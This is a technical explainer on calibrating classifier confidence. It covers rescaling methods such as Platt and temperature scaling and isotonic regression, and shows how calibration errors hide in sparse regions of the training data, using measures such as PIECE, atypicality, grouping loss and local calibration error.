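# Confidence calibration that depends on nearby training data

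## Confidence, calibration and methods that only rescale scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a tissue scan. Most classifiers also give a probability for the class they choose, called their confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, as when a hospital sends every diagnosis below 90% confidence to a doctor.

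The most widely used methods for correcting confidence that is too high or too low use only the classifier's output scores. Others also consider where the input lies relative to the training data, on the reasoning that a prediction with thousands of similar training examples behind it deserves more trust than one with none, even if the scores are the same. To judge how much the training data add, we need to know fairly precisely what rescaling the scores can do on its own.

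### From an input to a confidence

The inner layers of a neural network classifier turn its input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The space of all such vectors is the network's feature space. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of features, but this example uses two. If one photograph has the features (1, 0.5) and another has (1.2, 0.4), they lie about 0.22 apart, so the network represents them as similar. A photograph with the features (1, 40) lies far from both.

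The last layer then computes one raw score per class from the feature vector. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

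### What calibration means and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80% should be right. The condition concerns groups of predictions, and confidence alone defines the groups. A classifier can satisfy it while being right 95% of the time on familiar inputs and 65% of the time on an equal number of unfamiliar ones, all with the same stated confidence of 0.8. (When such a difference separates dense from sparse regions of the data, it goes by the name of proximity bias.)

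With finite data nobody can check the condition at every value of p. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

In a set of 100 predictions, twenty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 12 of these are right, so the gap is zero. Another thirty have an average confidence of 0.80, and 21 are right, so their accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.10. The remaining fifty have an average confidence of 0.96, and 43 are right, so their accuracy is 0.86 and the gap is again 0.10. The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%.

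Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) point out in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* that the choice of bins can bias ECE or make it unstable. ECE also doesn't measure whether the predictions are useful. For example, a classifier for two equally common classes that always picks the same class with 50% confidence has an ECE near zero.

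Two other measures score each prediction separately. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, usually averaged over examples. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a fox, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. It is 0.18 for the cat and 1.33 for the fox. Because the Brier score of one prediction can't exceed 2, a single confident error affects it less than it affects the NLL.

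The true class probabilities minimise both measures in expectation, so both are sensible objectives for fitting. But both also improve when a classifier gets better at telling the classes apart. According to *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the programming library scikit-learn, a model with a lower Brier loss may even be worse calibrated if it discriminates much better. So a better Brier score or NLL does not by itself establish better calibration.

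Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that the neural networks of their day gave well-calibrated probabilities. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% and a modern 110-layer one had 16.5%. They argue that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by raising its confidence. In part of one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

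That older result does not hold for every large network. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, cites later evidence that Vision Transformers, a newer design of image network, tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on data like their training data. The evidence comes from Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They also cite a 2019 finding that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

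### Two inputs that both deserve 50%

The right probability of "cat" rather than "dog" can be 50% for two pictures for different reasons. Suppose the first is a badly blurred photograph, and the training set contains thousands of photographs with similar blur, half of which show cats. Another ten thousand would not change the probability, because the two classes overlap at this level of blur. The second picture comes from a thermal camera, and the training set contains only daylight photographs. Its probability is 50% because there are no thermal images to learn from, and a few hundred labelled ones might move it close to 0 or 1.

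Uncertainty from noise or class overlap, as with the blurred photograph, is aleatoric. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, as with the thermal image, is epistemic, and more examples can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this split is a modelling convention that depends on the model class and the available features. If the classifier receives a sound recording along with the blurred photograph, much of the overlap that seemed irreducible turns out to have been due to missing information.

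A single confidence figure cannot distinguish the two cases, even when it is correct for both. The softmax also doesn't guarantee 50% confidence for the thermal image. The last layer computes the confidence from the image's position in feature space, and the result may well be 99%.

### Four ways to rescale scores

Platt scaling, temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression are post-hoc calibration methods, which correct a trained model's confidence without retraining it. Each fits a small correction on labelled examples kept out of training, called the calibration set.

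**Platt scaling** came first in machine learning. In 1999 Platt, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities from support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes and give each input a score f. The score is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary. Platt passes it through an S-shaped curve:

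P(positive | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

A sets the steepness and is normally negative, so that higher scores give higher probabilities, and B shifts the curve sideways. Platt chooses both to minimise the NLL. Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that this is a convex problem, so a proper search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Platt also softens the labels slightly to keep the curve from becoming too steep on a small set. With 98 positive and 48 negative examples, the targets are 99/100 and 1/50 instead of 1 and 0.

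The scores must come from data that the machine did not train on, because training gives many of the training examples a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new inputs do not follow that pattern. Platt proposes holding out 30% of the data, or splitting the data in three and scoring each part with a machine trained on the other two.

**Temperature scaling** is a simpler related method that works for any number of classes. It divides all logits by a single temperature T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities go from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the classes never changes. Guo and colleagues popularized the method, although *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that the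 statistician David Cox published in 1958.

One fits the temperature T by minimising the NLL on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is also convex (in 1/T) and has a single solution if the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction. A small, easy calibration set can therefore make overconfidence worse. Forbidding temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard.

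They also show that, at the best temperature, the average NLL on the calibration set equals the average NLL expected if the labels were sampled from the model's own rescaled probabilities. This condition constrains only the overall average, so a region of feature space with 1% of the calibration examples gets 1% of the weight, and excess confidence there can cancel against excess caution elsewhere.

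**Histogram binning** makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. For a two-class problem, it divides the range of predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each prediction with the share of positive calibration examples in its bin. If 200 calibration examples have predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 and 140 of them are positive, every later input in that bin gets a probability of 0.70. A bin can end up with a lower value than the bin below it.

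**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, choosing the edges and heights of the steps to minimise the squared error. Suppose three calibration examples have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and labels of 1, 0 and 1. The first two labels are in the wrong order, so the best fit gives both their average label, 0.5, and gives the third example a value of 1. With more than two classes, both binning and isotonic regression usually treat each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and then renormalise, which can change the predicted class.

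Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. Some of their ECE figures, in percent and with 15 bins:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet photographs, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| News articles, 20 topics, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
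| Film reviews, 5 grades, TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.09 | 1.65 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removes most of the measured calibration error on the photographs and does about as well as other methods on text. Fitting more numbers did not help. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full K × K matrix and adds an offset for each class, fits 10,100 numbers on CIFAR-100 and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro have since proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes a predicted class. Practitioners also apply temperature scaling to the averaged output of several networks, where it interacts with the averaging.

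All these tests drew the calibration set and the test set from the same source, with a single label per example. Dogah studied what happens when people disagree about the label. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements for each sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full spread of human labels, then used the Brier score to compare both against that spread. The temperature fitted to single labels scored worse in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.003 on photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

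The comparison somewhat favours the temperature from human labels, because Dogah chose it to minimise the Brier score on one half of a collection and used the other half for the test. The direction of the result is still plausible, because single labels don't show class overlap, so a temperature fitted to them comes out too low for ambiguous inputs.

### What the scores leave out

Write z(x) for the scores that a classifier produces for an input x. Each of the four methods computes

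corrected confidence = g(z(x)),

where the function g stays fixed after fitting. If two inputs have identical scores, they get identical confidence, whatever else distinguishes them. Return to the feature space with two features, and suppose that the last layer uses only the first one, as the logit for "cat", and its negative as the logit for "dog". The photographs at (1, 0.5) and (1, 40) then both have logits of 1 and −1 and a confidence of 0.88. If the second feature lies between 0 and 1 in every training photograph, one of the two is ordinary and the other is like nothing in the training set. A temperature of 2 lowers both to 0.73. No choice of temperature, curve or bins can pull them apart.

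This limitation was clear from the start. Before Platt, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine, had split the feature space into the direction that the score measures and all the remaining directions, and made the probability depend on both. His method had to solve a system of linear equations for every new input. Platt's curve avoids this step, but its probability no longer depends on the remaining directions.

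Suppose that, among inputs with the same scores, a fraction w lie in well-covered regions, where the classifier is right with probability a, and the rest lie in sparse regions, where it is right with probability b. The best possible g gives all of these inputs a confidence of w·a + (1 − w)·b, which is 0.905 when w = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.5. This confidence is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but slightly too low for inputs in well-covered regions and far too high for those in sparse regions. If half the inputs come from sparse regions when the classifier is in use, it is right 72.5% of the time, but the stated confidence is still 0.905.

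Exactly equal scores are rare in practice, especially with a thousand classes. Unfamiliar inputs may also tend to produce a recognisable pattern of logits, in which case a flexible enough g could lower their confidence without measuring a distance. The case for looking at the training data depends heavily on how much of this information the scores already contain, which is an empirical question.

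Rescaling is also limited in how it can reorder inputs. In a two-class problem, a strictly increasing map of the score, such as Platt scaling, doesn't change how inputs rank by predicted probability of the positive class. A clinic that sends the hundred patients with the highest predicted risk for a further test will pick the same hundred before and after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can give two inputs the same probability but cannot reverse their order, while histogram binning can reverse the order only by moving whole bins.

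With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, and so which prediction a user should trust more. Suppose one input has logits of 10, 9 and 0 and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses the order. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, and in the second input both of the equally placed runners-up gain, whereas the first input has only one class close to the top. This reordering depends only on the logits and would be the same wherever the two inputs lay.

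### Temperatures that vary with the scores

Some newer methods give each input its own temperature. In parameterised temperature scaling, which Tomani and colleagues introduced, a small neural network computes the temperature from the ten largest logits, sorted by size. This network has two hidden layers of five units each and is trained on the calibration set with a squared-error loss. For VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 12.96% without correction, 3.64% with a single temperature and 0.82% with the variable one. On ImageNet, a single temperature raised the ECE of one small network, MobileNetV2, from 2.98% to 5.91%, while the variable temperature lowered it to 1.43%. The gains over other flexible methods were often small. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, ECE was 0.97% with the variable temperature and 1.02% with a weighted mix of three temperatures.

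These numbers are decent evidence that a single temperature is not enough. They provide little evidence about sparse regions, because two inputs with the same ten largest logits still receive the same temperature.

A method from June 2026 uses even less information. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, plotted the gap between accuracy and confidence against the rank of the confidence. On ordinary data the largest gaps occurred among the least confident predictions. When some classes had far more training examples than others, the largest gaps moved to the middle of the range. They therefore set

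T(x) = a·(1 − q(x)) + b,

where q(x) is the share of calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than that of x, and a and b are two positive numbers that minimise the NLL on the calibration set. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, for instance, an input near the bottom of the ranking (q = 0.05) gets a temperature of 1.75 and one near the top (q = 0.95) gets 0.85.

Chakraborty and colleagues report better calibration than earlier post-hoc methods on image and text tasks, including under distribution shift. They attribute the robustness to their use of ranks, which don't change when a shift stretches all the confidences but preserves their order. This argument has a gap, because the formula ranks each new confidence among the old calibration confidences. A shift that inflates every confidence therefore also raises every q and lowers every temperature. The ranks would stay the same only if one recomputed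 them on the shifted data. The rule also adjusts in the wrong direction for a single unfamiliar input with a softmax confidence of 99%, because the input ranks near the top and so receives one of the lowest temperatures.

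## Calibration errors hidden in sparse regions of the data

A classifier can assign the wrong confidence to every input and still have an ECE of zero. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Half the inputs lie in a dense region of the data, where the classifier is right 90% of the time, and half lie in a sparse region, where it is right 50% of the time. Every prediction has a confidence of 0.7.

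If a diagnostic model gives every prediction 70% confidence, it can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be miscalibrated in every region of the data. For example, half of its predictions may fall in a dense region, where 90% are right, and half in a sparse region, where 50% are right. Overall, 70% are right, so the ECE is zero, but the confidence is 0.2 too low in the dense region and 0.2 too high in the sparse one. A hospital that sends every diagnosis below 60% confidence to a doctor would send none of these, although half of the diagnoses in the sparse region are wrong.

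### Splitting the error by proximity

Xiong and colleagues measure how closely other data surround an input x with a score called proximity:

D(x) = exp(−average distance from x to its 10 nearest neighbours)

An input's proximity measures how close it is to its neighbours in a held-out validation set. It is calculated from the average distance between the feature vectors that enter the network's last layer. An average distance of 0.22 gives a proximity of 0.8, and one of 1.61 gives 0.2. A model has proximity bias if its accuracy on inputs with the same confidence depends on their proximity.

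To measure the resulting error, they define the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE):

PIECE = average over all inputs of |P(correct | confidence = p, proximity = d) − p|

Here p and d are the input's confidence and proximity. The exact form of ECE is the same average without the condition on d. In the example, the gap has size 0.2 in both regions, so PIECE is 0.2.

PIECE can never be lower than ECE. For inputs with the same confidence p, let g(d) be the signed gap P(correct | p, d) − p at proximity d. ECE averages these gaps before taking the absolute value, so +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, whereas PIECE takes the absolute values before averaging. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values (a case of Jensen's inequality), so PIECE is at least as large as ECE at every confidence level, and therefore also when averaged over all levels.

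ECE and PIECE are equal whenever the gaps at each confidence level all have the same sign. Suppose the accuracies were 0.65 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The gaps would be −0.05 and −0.2, and both measures would be 0.125, even though accuracy would differ by 15 points at the same confidence. The difference between PIECE and ECE therefore measures only how much error cancels, and a model can have a strong proximity bias even when the two are equal.

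In practice, Xiong and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 equal groups by confidence and split each group into 10 by proximity, which makes 150 cells. Some of their results for ImageNet, in percent, with ECE before the slash and PIECE after it:

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression (multi-class version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 10.94 / 11.02 | 5.19 / 5.90 | 1.11 / 3.39 |
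| ResNet-50 | 8.72 / 8.91 | 5.12 / 5.46 | 1.03 / 1.98 |
| BEiT | 3.61 / 4.23 | 2.99 / 3.54 | 0.45 / 1.80 |
| ViT | 1.18 / 2.00 | 1.49 / 2.15 | 0.89 / 1.77 |

When a network's confidence is badly off overall, most gaps between its confidence and accuracy have the same sign, so they cancel little when averaged. But after isotonic regression removes most of the overall error, the MLP-Mixer's PIECE is three times its ECE.

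The smaller differences in the table may be partly due to chance. The inequality holds even when the data is split at random, because each cell's accuracy has a sampling error and taking the absolute value makes that error positive. With 25,000 test images, each cell holds about 167. In a perfectly calibrated cell, chance alone produces an average gap of about 2.5 points if the accuracy is 80%, and about 1.3 points if it is 95%. Much of the 1.8% to 2.0% that remains for three of the networks may therefore be noise.

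A test on sketches gives clearer evidence. Xiong and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for a large Vision Transformer on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 50,000 sketches of the same classes. ECE was only 0.28%, but PIECE was 4.24%. With about 333 sketches per cell, noise explains at most 2.2 points of that PIECE. Anyone who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the model was still well calibrated after the distribution shift.

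### Proximity bias in 504 image classifiers

Xiong and colleagues then tested for proximity bias in 504 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they sorted the images by proximity, split them into five equal groups and kept the densest and the sparsest. Images in the dense group tend to have higher confidence, so comparing the two groups' accuracies directly would be misleading. Instead, they drew 10,000 images from the dense group and paired each with an image of similar confidence from the sparse group, then did the same starting from the sparse group. They discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. The bias index is the accuracy of the matched dense images minus the accuracy of the matched sparse ones, so an index of 0.05 means predictions with similar confidence are right five percentage points less often in sparse regions.

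A rank-sum test found a significant difference at the 5% level for over 80% of the models. With 504 tests, about 25 would pass that threshold by chance, so Xiong and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The difference remained significant for 72% of the models.

These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because a rank-sum test treats repeated images as independent. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so each fifth holds at most 10,000, and drawing and matching in both directions must reuse many of them. Significance also doesn't measure the size of the bias. With 10,000 images on each side, the test can detect a difference of little more than one percentage point.

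More accurate models tended to have a larger bias index, and among these, transformers had a larger index than convolutional networks. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average, as Vision Transformers tend to be on familiar data, and still treat dense and sparse regions differently.

Temperature scaling left the bias index about as large as before. With two classes, scaling could not have reduced it, because matched images still match afterward and keep their predicted classes. With a thousand classes, the images match only approximately after scaling, but the bias still persisted.

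Confidence falls as proximity falls, but accuracy falls faster. Overfitting may be one cause. Accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on the training set than on the validation set for low-proximity images, but only 0.6 points higher for high-proximity images. A network can memorise an isolated training image and become very confident about it without learning anything that helps with a new image in the same region. The comparison doesn't prove that memorisation causes the excess confidence, since images in sparse regions may be harder for other reasons.

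### Atypical inputs at the same confidence

Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They call an input atypical if it would be improbable under every class:

a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y)

They estimated these probabilities by fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class's training examples in feature space. They then grouped a ResNet-18's predictions by confidence and atypicality. At confidences between 0.66 and 0.94, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 points in the most typical fifth of the inputs, by 12, 20 and 26 points in the next three fifths, and by 35 points in the most atypical fifth. Above 0.94, the excess rose from 3 to 15 points. In the lowest band, between 0.02 and 0.22, it hardly changed (7 to 9 points).

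Those differences are much larger than statistical significance requires, but the test images mixed ordinary photographs with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The most atypical fifth presumably contains many of the renditions, so the figures reflect both sparsity within the familiar data and a distribution shift. On ImageNet alone, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found lower accuracy and higher ECE for atypical inputs, though that comparison doesn't hold confidence constant. When they fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the temperatures were higher for the more atypical groups.

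They also prove that this can happen in logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from a weighted sum of the features, without overfitting of the usual kind. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities have the same form as the model and that the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre. If the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples and the true weights are small enough, the fitted classifier is overconfident on average, and more so in each successively more atypical group.

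The fitted weights point in a slightly different direction from the true ones, so the true probability also depends on directions that the fitted score ignores. Far from the centre, inputs with the same fitted score differ more along those directions, so their true probabilities vary more. For scores on the positive side, this variation pulls the average true probability down towards 50%, while the stated confidence stays the same.

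Xiong and colleagues and Yuksekgonul and colleagues both go on to propose corrections that use these scores, ProCal and atypicality-aware recalibration.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

In both studies, confidence was too high in sparse regions but didn't generally rise there. It can rise for inputs much further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an incoming value t into max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at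 a constant rate. Unless the rates are equal, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

A network with a single input x is enough to see this. Suppose all the dogs in the training data lie between −1 and 0 and all the cats between 0 and 1, and the logits are

z_cat = 2·max(0, x) − 1.9·max(0, x − 1)

z_dog = 2·max(0, −x)

At x = 1, where the training data end, the logits are 2 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" is 0.88. Beyond that point the cat logit's rise slows to 0.1 per unit but never stops. The logit reaches 3 at x = 11, where the confidence is 0.95, and 12 at x = 101, where the confidence is 0.99999. A temperature of 2 only moves the point where the confidence reaches 0.99999 from x = 101 to x = 221.

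Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have logits with the same linear part in any of the regions. They also show that the architecture is responsible. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the logits are sums of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade to zero with distance, so confidence falls towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

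The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high. As Hein and colleagues note, it also doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In the ImageNet models, confidence fell as proximity fell, so unlimited growth of the logits is probably not the main cause of their proximity bias.

### Variation that density does not explain

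Proximity and atypicality each reduce an input's position to one number. If a classifier is overconfident in one dense region and underconfident in another, sorting by either number will mix the two together. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, consider all the variation in true probability among inputs with the same confidence. They start from a known decomposition of the expected value of a score such as the Brier score or the NLL:

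expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss comes from the difference between the confidence and the average accuracy at that confidence. The grouping loss comes from differences between that average and the true probability for each input. The irreducible loss is what would remain if every stated probability were right.

In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, we can score each prediction by the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The calibration loss is zero. Each true probability lies 0.2 from the average of 0.7, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The total is 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, which is the expected squared error of a correct 70% forecast. A one-to-one rescaling of the confidence can't reduce the grouping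 loss, because inputs that shared a confidence before the rescaling still share one afterwards.

Nobody knows the true probability for each input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the hidden error. Within each confidence bin, a decision tree divides the feature space into regions where accuracy seems to differ. They choose the regions with one half of the data and measure the accuracies with the other half. They then subtract the variation expected from sampling noise and from mixing slightly different confidences in one bin. The result is only a lower bound because probabilities can also vary within a region.

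Most of the 15 ImageNet-trained image networks tested had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, and it remained after isotonic regression. A ConvNeXt network, for example, was calibrated on average after this correction but strongly overconfident in one half of the feature space and underconfident in the other. Corrupted photographs gave similar results, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs the estimated grouping loss was small or absent. A language model that assigned questions to topics likewise showed grouping loss only on topics it hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

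This is compatible with the apparently conflicting finding that most ImageNet models have proximity bias on ordinary photographs, if the bias is usually small. A difference of four percentage points between two equal halves of a bin adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the grouping loss, yet a rank-sum test with 10,000 images on each side would easily detect it. Overall, the effect seems widespread but often modest on familiar data, and much larger under distribution shift.

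### Local calibration error

Instead of dividing the feature space into regions, Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, place a soft neighbourhood around each input. Their local calibration error (LCE) is a weighted average over the examples in the same confidence bin as x:

LCE(x) = |Σ k(x, x_i) × (confidence_i − correct_i)| / Σ k(x, x_i)

Here correct_i is 1 if the prediction for x_i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight k(x, x_i) is 1 when x and x_i have identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A number called the bandwidth sets how fast it falls. The maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest LCE of any input.

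Suppose a bin contains three examples, each with a confidence of 0.8. The example closest to x has a weight of 1 and a wrong prediction, so its difference is +0.8. The other two have weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and correct predictions, so each difference is −0.2. The LCE is (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.02) / 1.6 = 0.425. With equal weights, it would be 0.13.

Luo and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In its best-calibrated confidence bin, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411. Sampling noise inflates this average of absolute values too, but a map of the feature space showed clusters of images with high LCE inside the bin.

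The MLCE depends on the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is very large, all weights approach 1 and the MLCE becomes the largest gap in any ordinary confidence bin. If it is very small, each test image's only neighbour is itself, so its LCE is |confidence − correct|, and a single wrong prediction with a confidence near 1 brings the MLCE close to 1. This would happen even with a classifier whose confidence was exactly right for every input, since some of its predictions with 99% confidence would still be wrong. Luo and colleagues chose an intermediate value after plotting the MLCE against the bandwidth.

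*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) extends LCE from the predicted class to all classes and introduces LoCal Nets, networks trained for better local calibration. The paper proves an upper bound on the extended LCE with three parts: the model's actual local calibration error, a variance term that grows as the weights concentrate on fewer examples, and a bias term that grows as distant examples gain weight. The variance depends on an effective number of neighbours, 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. In the example above, the three neighbours carry only as much information as about two equally weighted ones. A narrower bandwidth lowers the bias but raises the variance, and no setting removes both with a finite amount of data.

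### Hidden regimes in language models

The measures so far take the feature space as given. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a new representation for the purpose. They want to estimate the signed error

δ(x) = P(correct | x) − confidence(x),

which is negative where the model is overconfident. For each input, they average the observed differences between outcome and confidence over its neighbours in the learned representation. If overconfident and underconfident examples lie side by side, these averages are near zero, so they train the representation to make the squares of the averages as large as possible. Without a further constraint, it could isolate every example and simply reproduce the noise in its label. A penalty on neighbourhoods with too little total weight discourages this.

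They first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters, in which the true logits differed from the model's by δ = −1, 0 and +1. The errors nearly cancelled overall, but the estimated δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the true δ on test data.

They then studied 12 open base language models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on four benchmarks covering medical exam questions, general knowledge and human preferences between chatbot answers. For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, they marked two regions, one with an estimated δ below −0.05 and one with an estimated δ above 0.05, and measured a smoothed version of ECE in each on held-out examples. In 18 pairs, the worse region had an error at least 0.06 higher than the test set as a whole, and it contained 41% of the test examples on average. In other pairs, the model was about equally overconfident everywhere,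 so a global correction might be good enough. In several model families, the variation increased with model size.

A region with 41% of the examples can hardly consist only of rare inputs, so some of the input-dependent miscalibration must have causes other than sparse data, such as a type of question that the model systematically misjudges. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried averaging over neighbours in the language models' own feature space. This mostly recovered the general overconfidence and missed the opposing regions, which suggests that a method based on ordinary feature distances would have missed them too.

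### Why no test can check every input

All of these measures pool the outcomes of different inputs, because most datasets contain each input only once, with one label. A classifier might give every prediction a confidence of 0.7. If every prediction has a 70% chance of being right, this confidence is exactly right for every input. But the outcome for a given input might never vary, so that the prediction is always right for a randomly scattered 70% of inputs and always wrong for the rest. The confidence is then wrong for every input, by 0.3 where the prediction is right and by 0.7 where it is wrong. If no input occurs twice, test data from these two cases look the same, with 70% correct predictions in no particular pattern.

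*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a limit on testing whether numerical forecasts are calibrated for individual inputs. Suppose that no single input has a positive probability of occurring and that a test sometimes accepts a forecaster that doesn't randomise its forecasts. Then there is another data distribution under which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated for individual inputs and the test accepts it at least as often.

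For two-class problems, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derives a minimum width for any confidence interval for the probability of a label given the features, if the interval must be valid without assumptions about the data. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), this minimum doesn't shrink as the sample size n grows if exact inputs never repeat. If the features can take M different values, the width can shrink towards zero when M is much smaller than n², but not when M is much larger. A random sample also starts to contain the same value twice when n² is roughly equal to M. With 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, far fewer than the number of possible photographs. Collecting many labels for the same input, as in the collection with about 51 human labels per photograph, avoids the problem for those inputs.

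The other solution is to assume that the true probability changes smoothly. If it can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, then 400 neighbours within half a unit of x are enough to estimate its value at x to within 0.05, plus a sampling error of about 0.02. If it can change by 2 per unit, the same neighbours provide no guarantee about its value at x. Zhao and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to verify and become less useful as the number of dimensions grows.

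Ordinary calibration tests also rely on a version of this assumption. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that miscalibration can be detected from finite data only if the class probabilities are sufficiently smooth functions of the predictions. But a confidence is a single number between 0 and 1, so a few thousand examples cover that range well. The same examples would leave most of a feature space with hundreds of dimensions empty.

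Any figure for local calibration therefore depends on the feature space and the choice of cells, regions or bandwidth. That choice can also favour a particular method. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns of circularity when a method is evaluated on the same bins it used to fit its corrections. The same concern applies to a proximity-based correction if the main evidence for it is a lower PIECE, since both use the same proximity score.

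## Measuring how close an input is to the training data

A method that lowers confidence where training data are sparse needs a number that distinguishes sparse regions from dense ones. Five common measures are the distance to the k-th nearest training example, proximity, kernel density, the Mahalanobis distance and the density from a normalising flow, but none of them is the probability that a prediction is correct.

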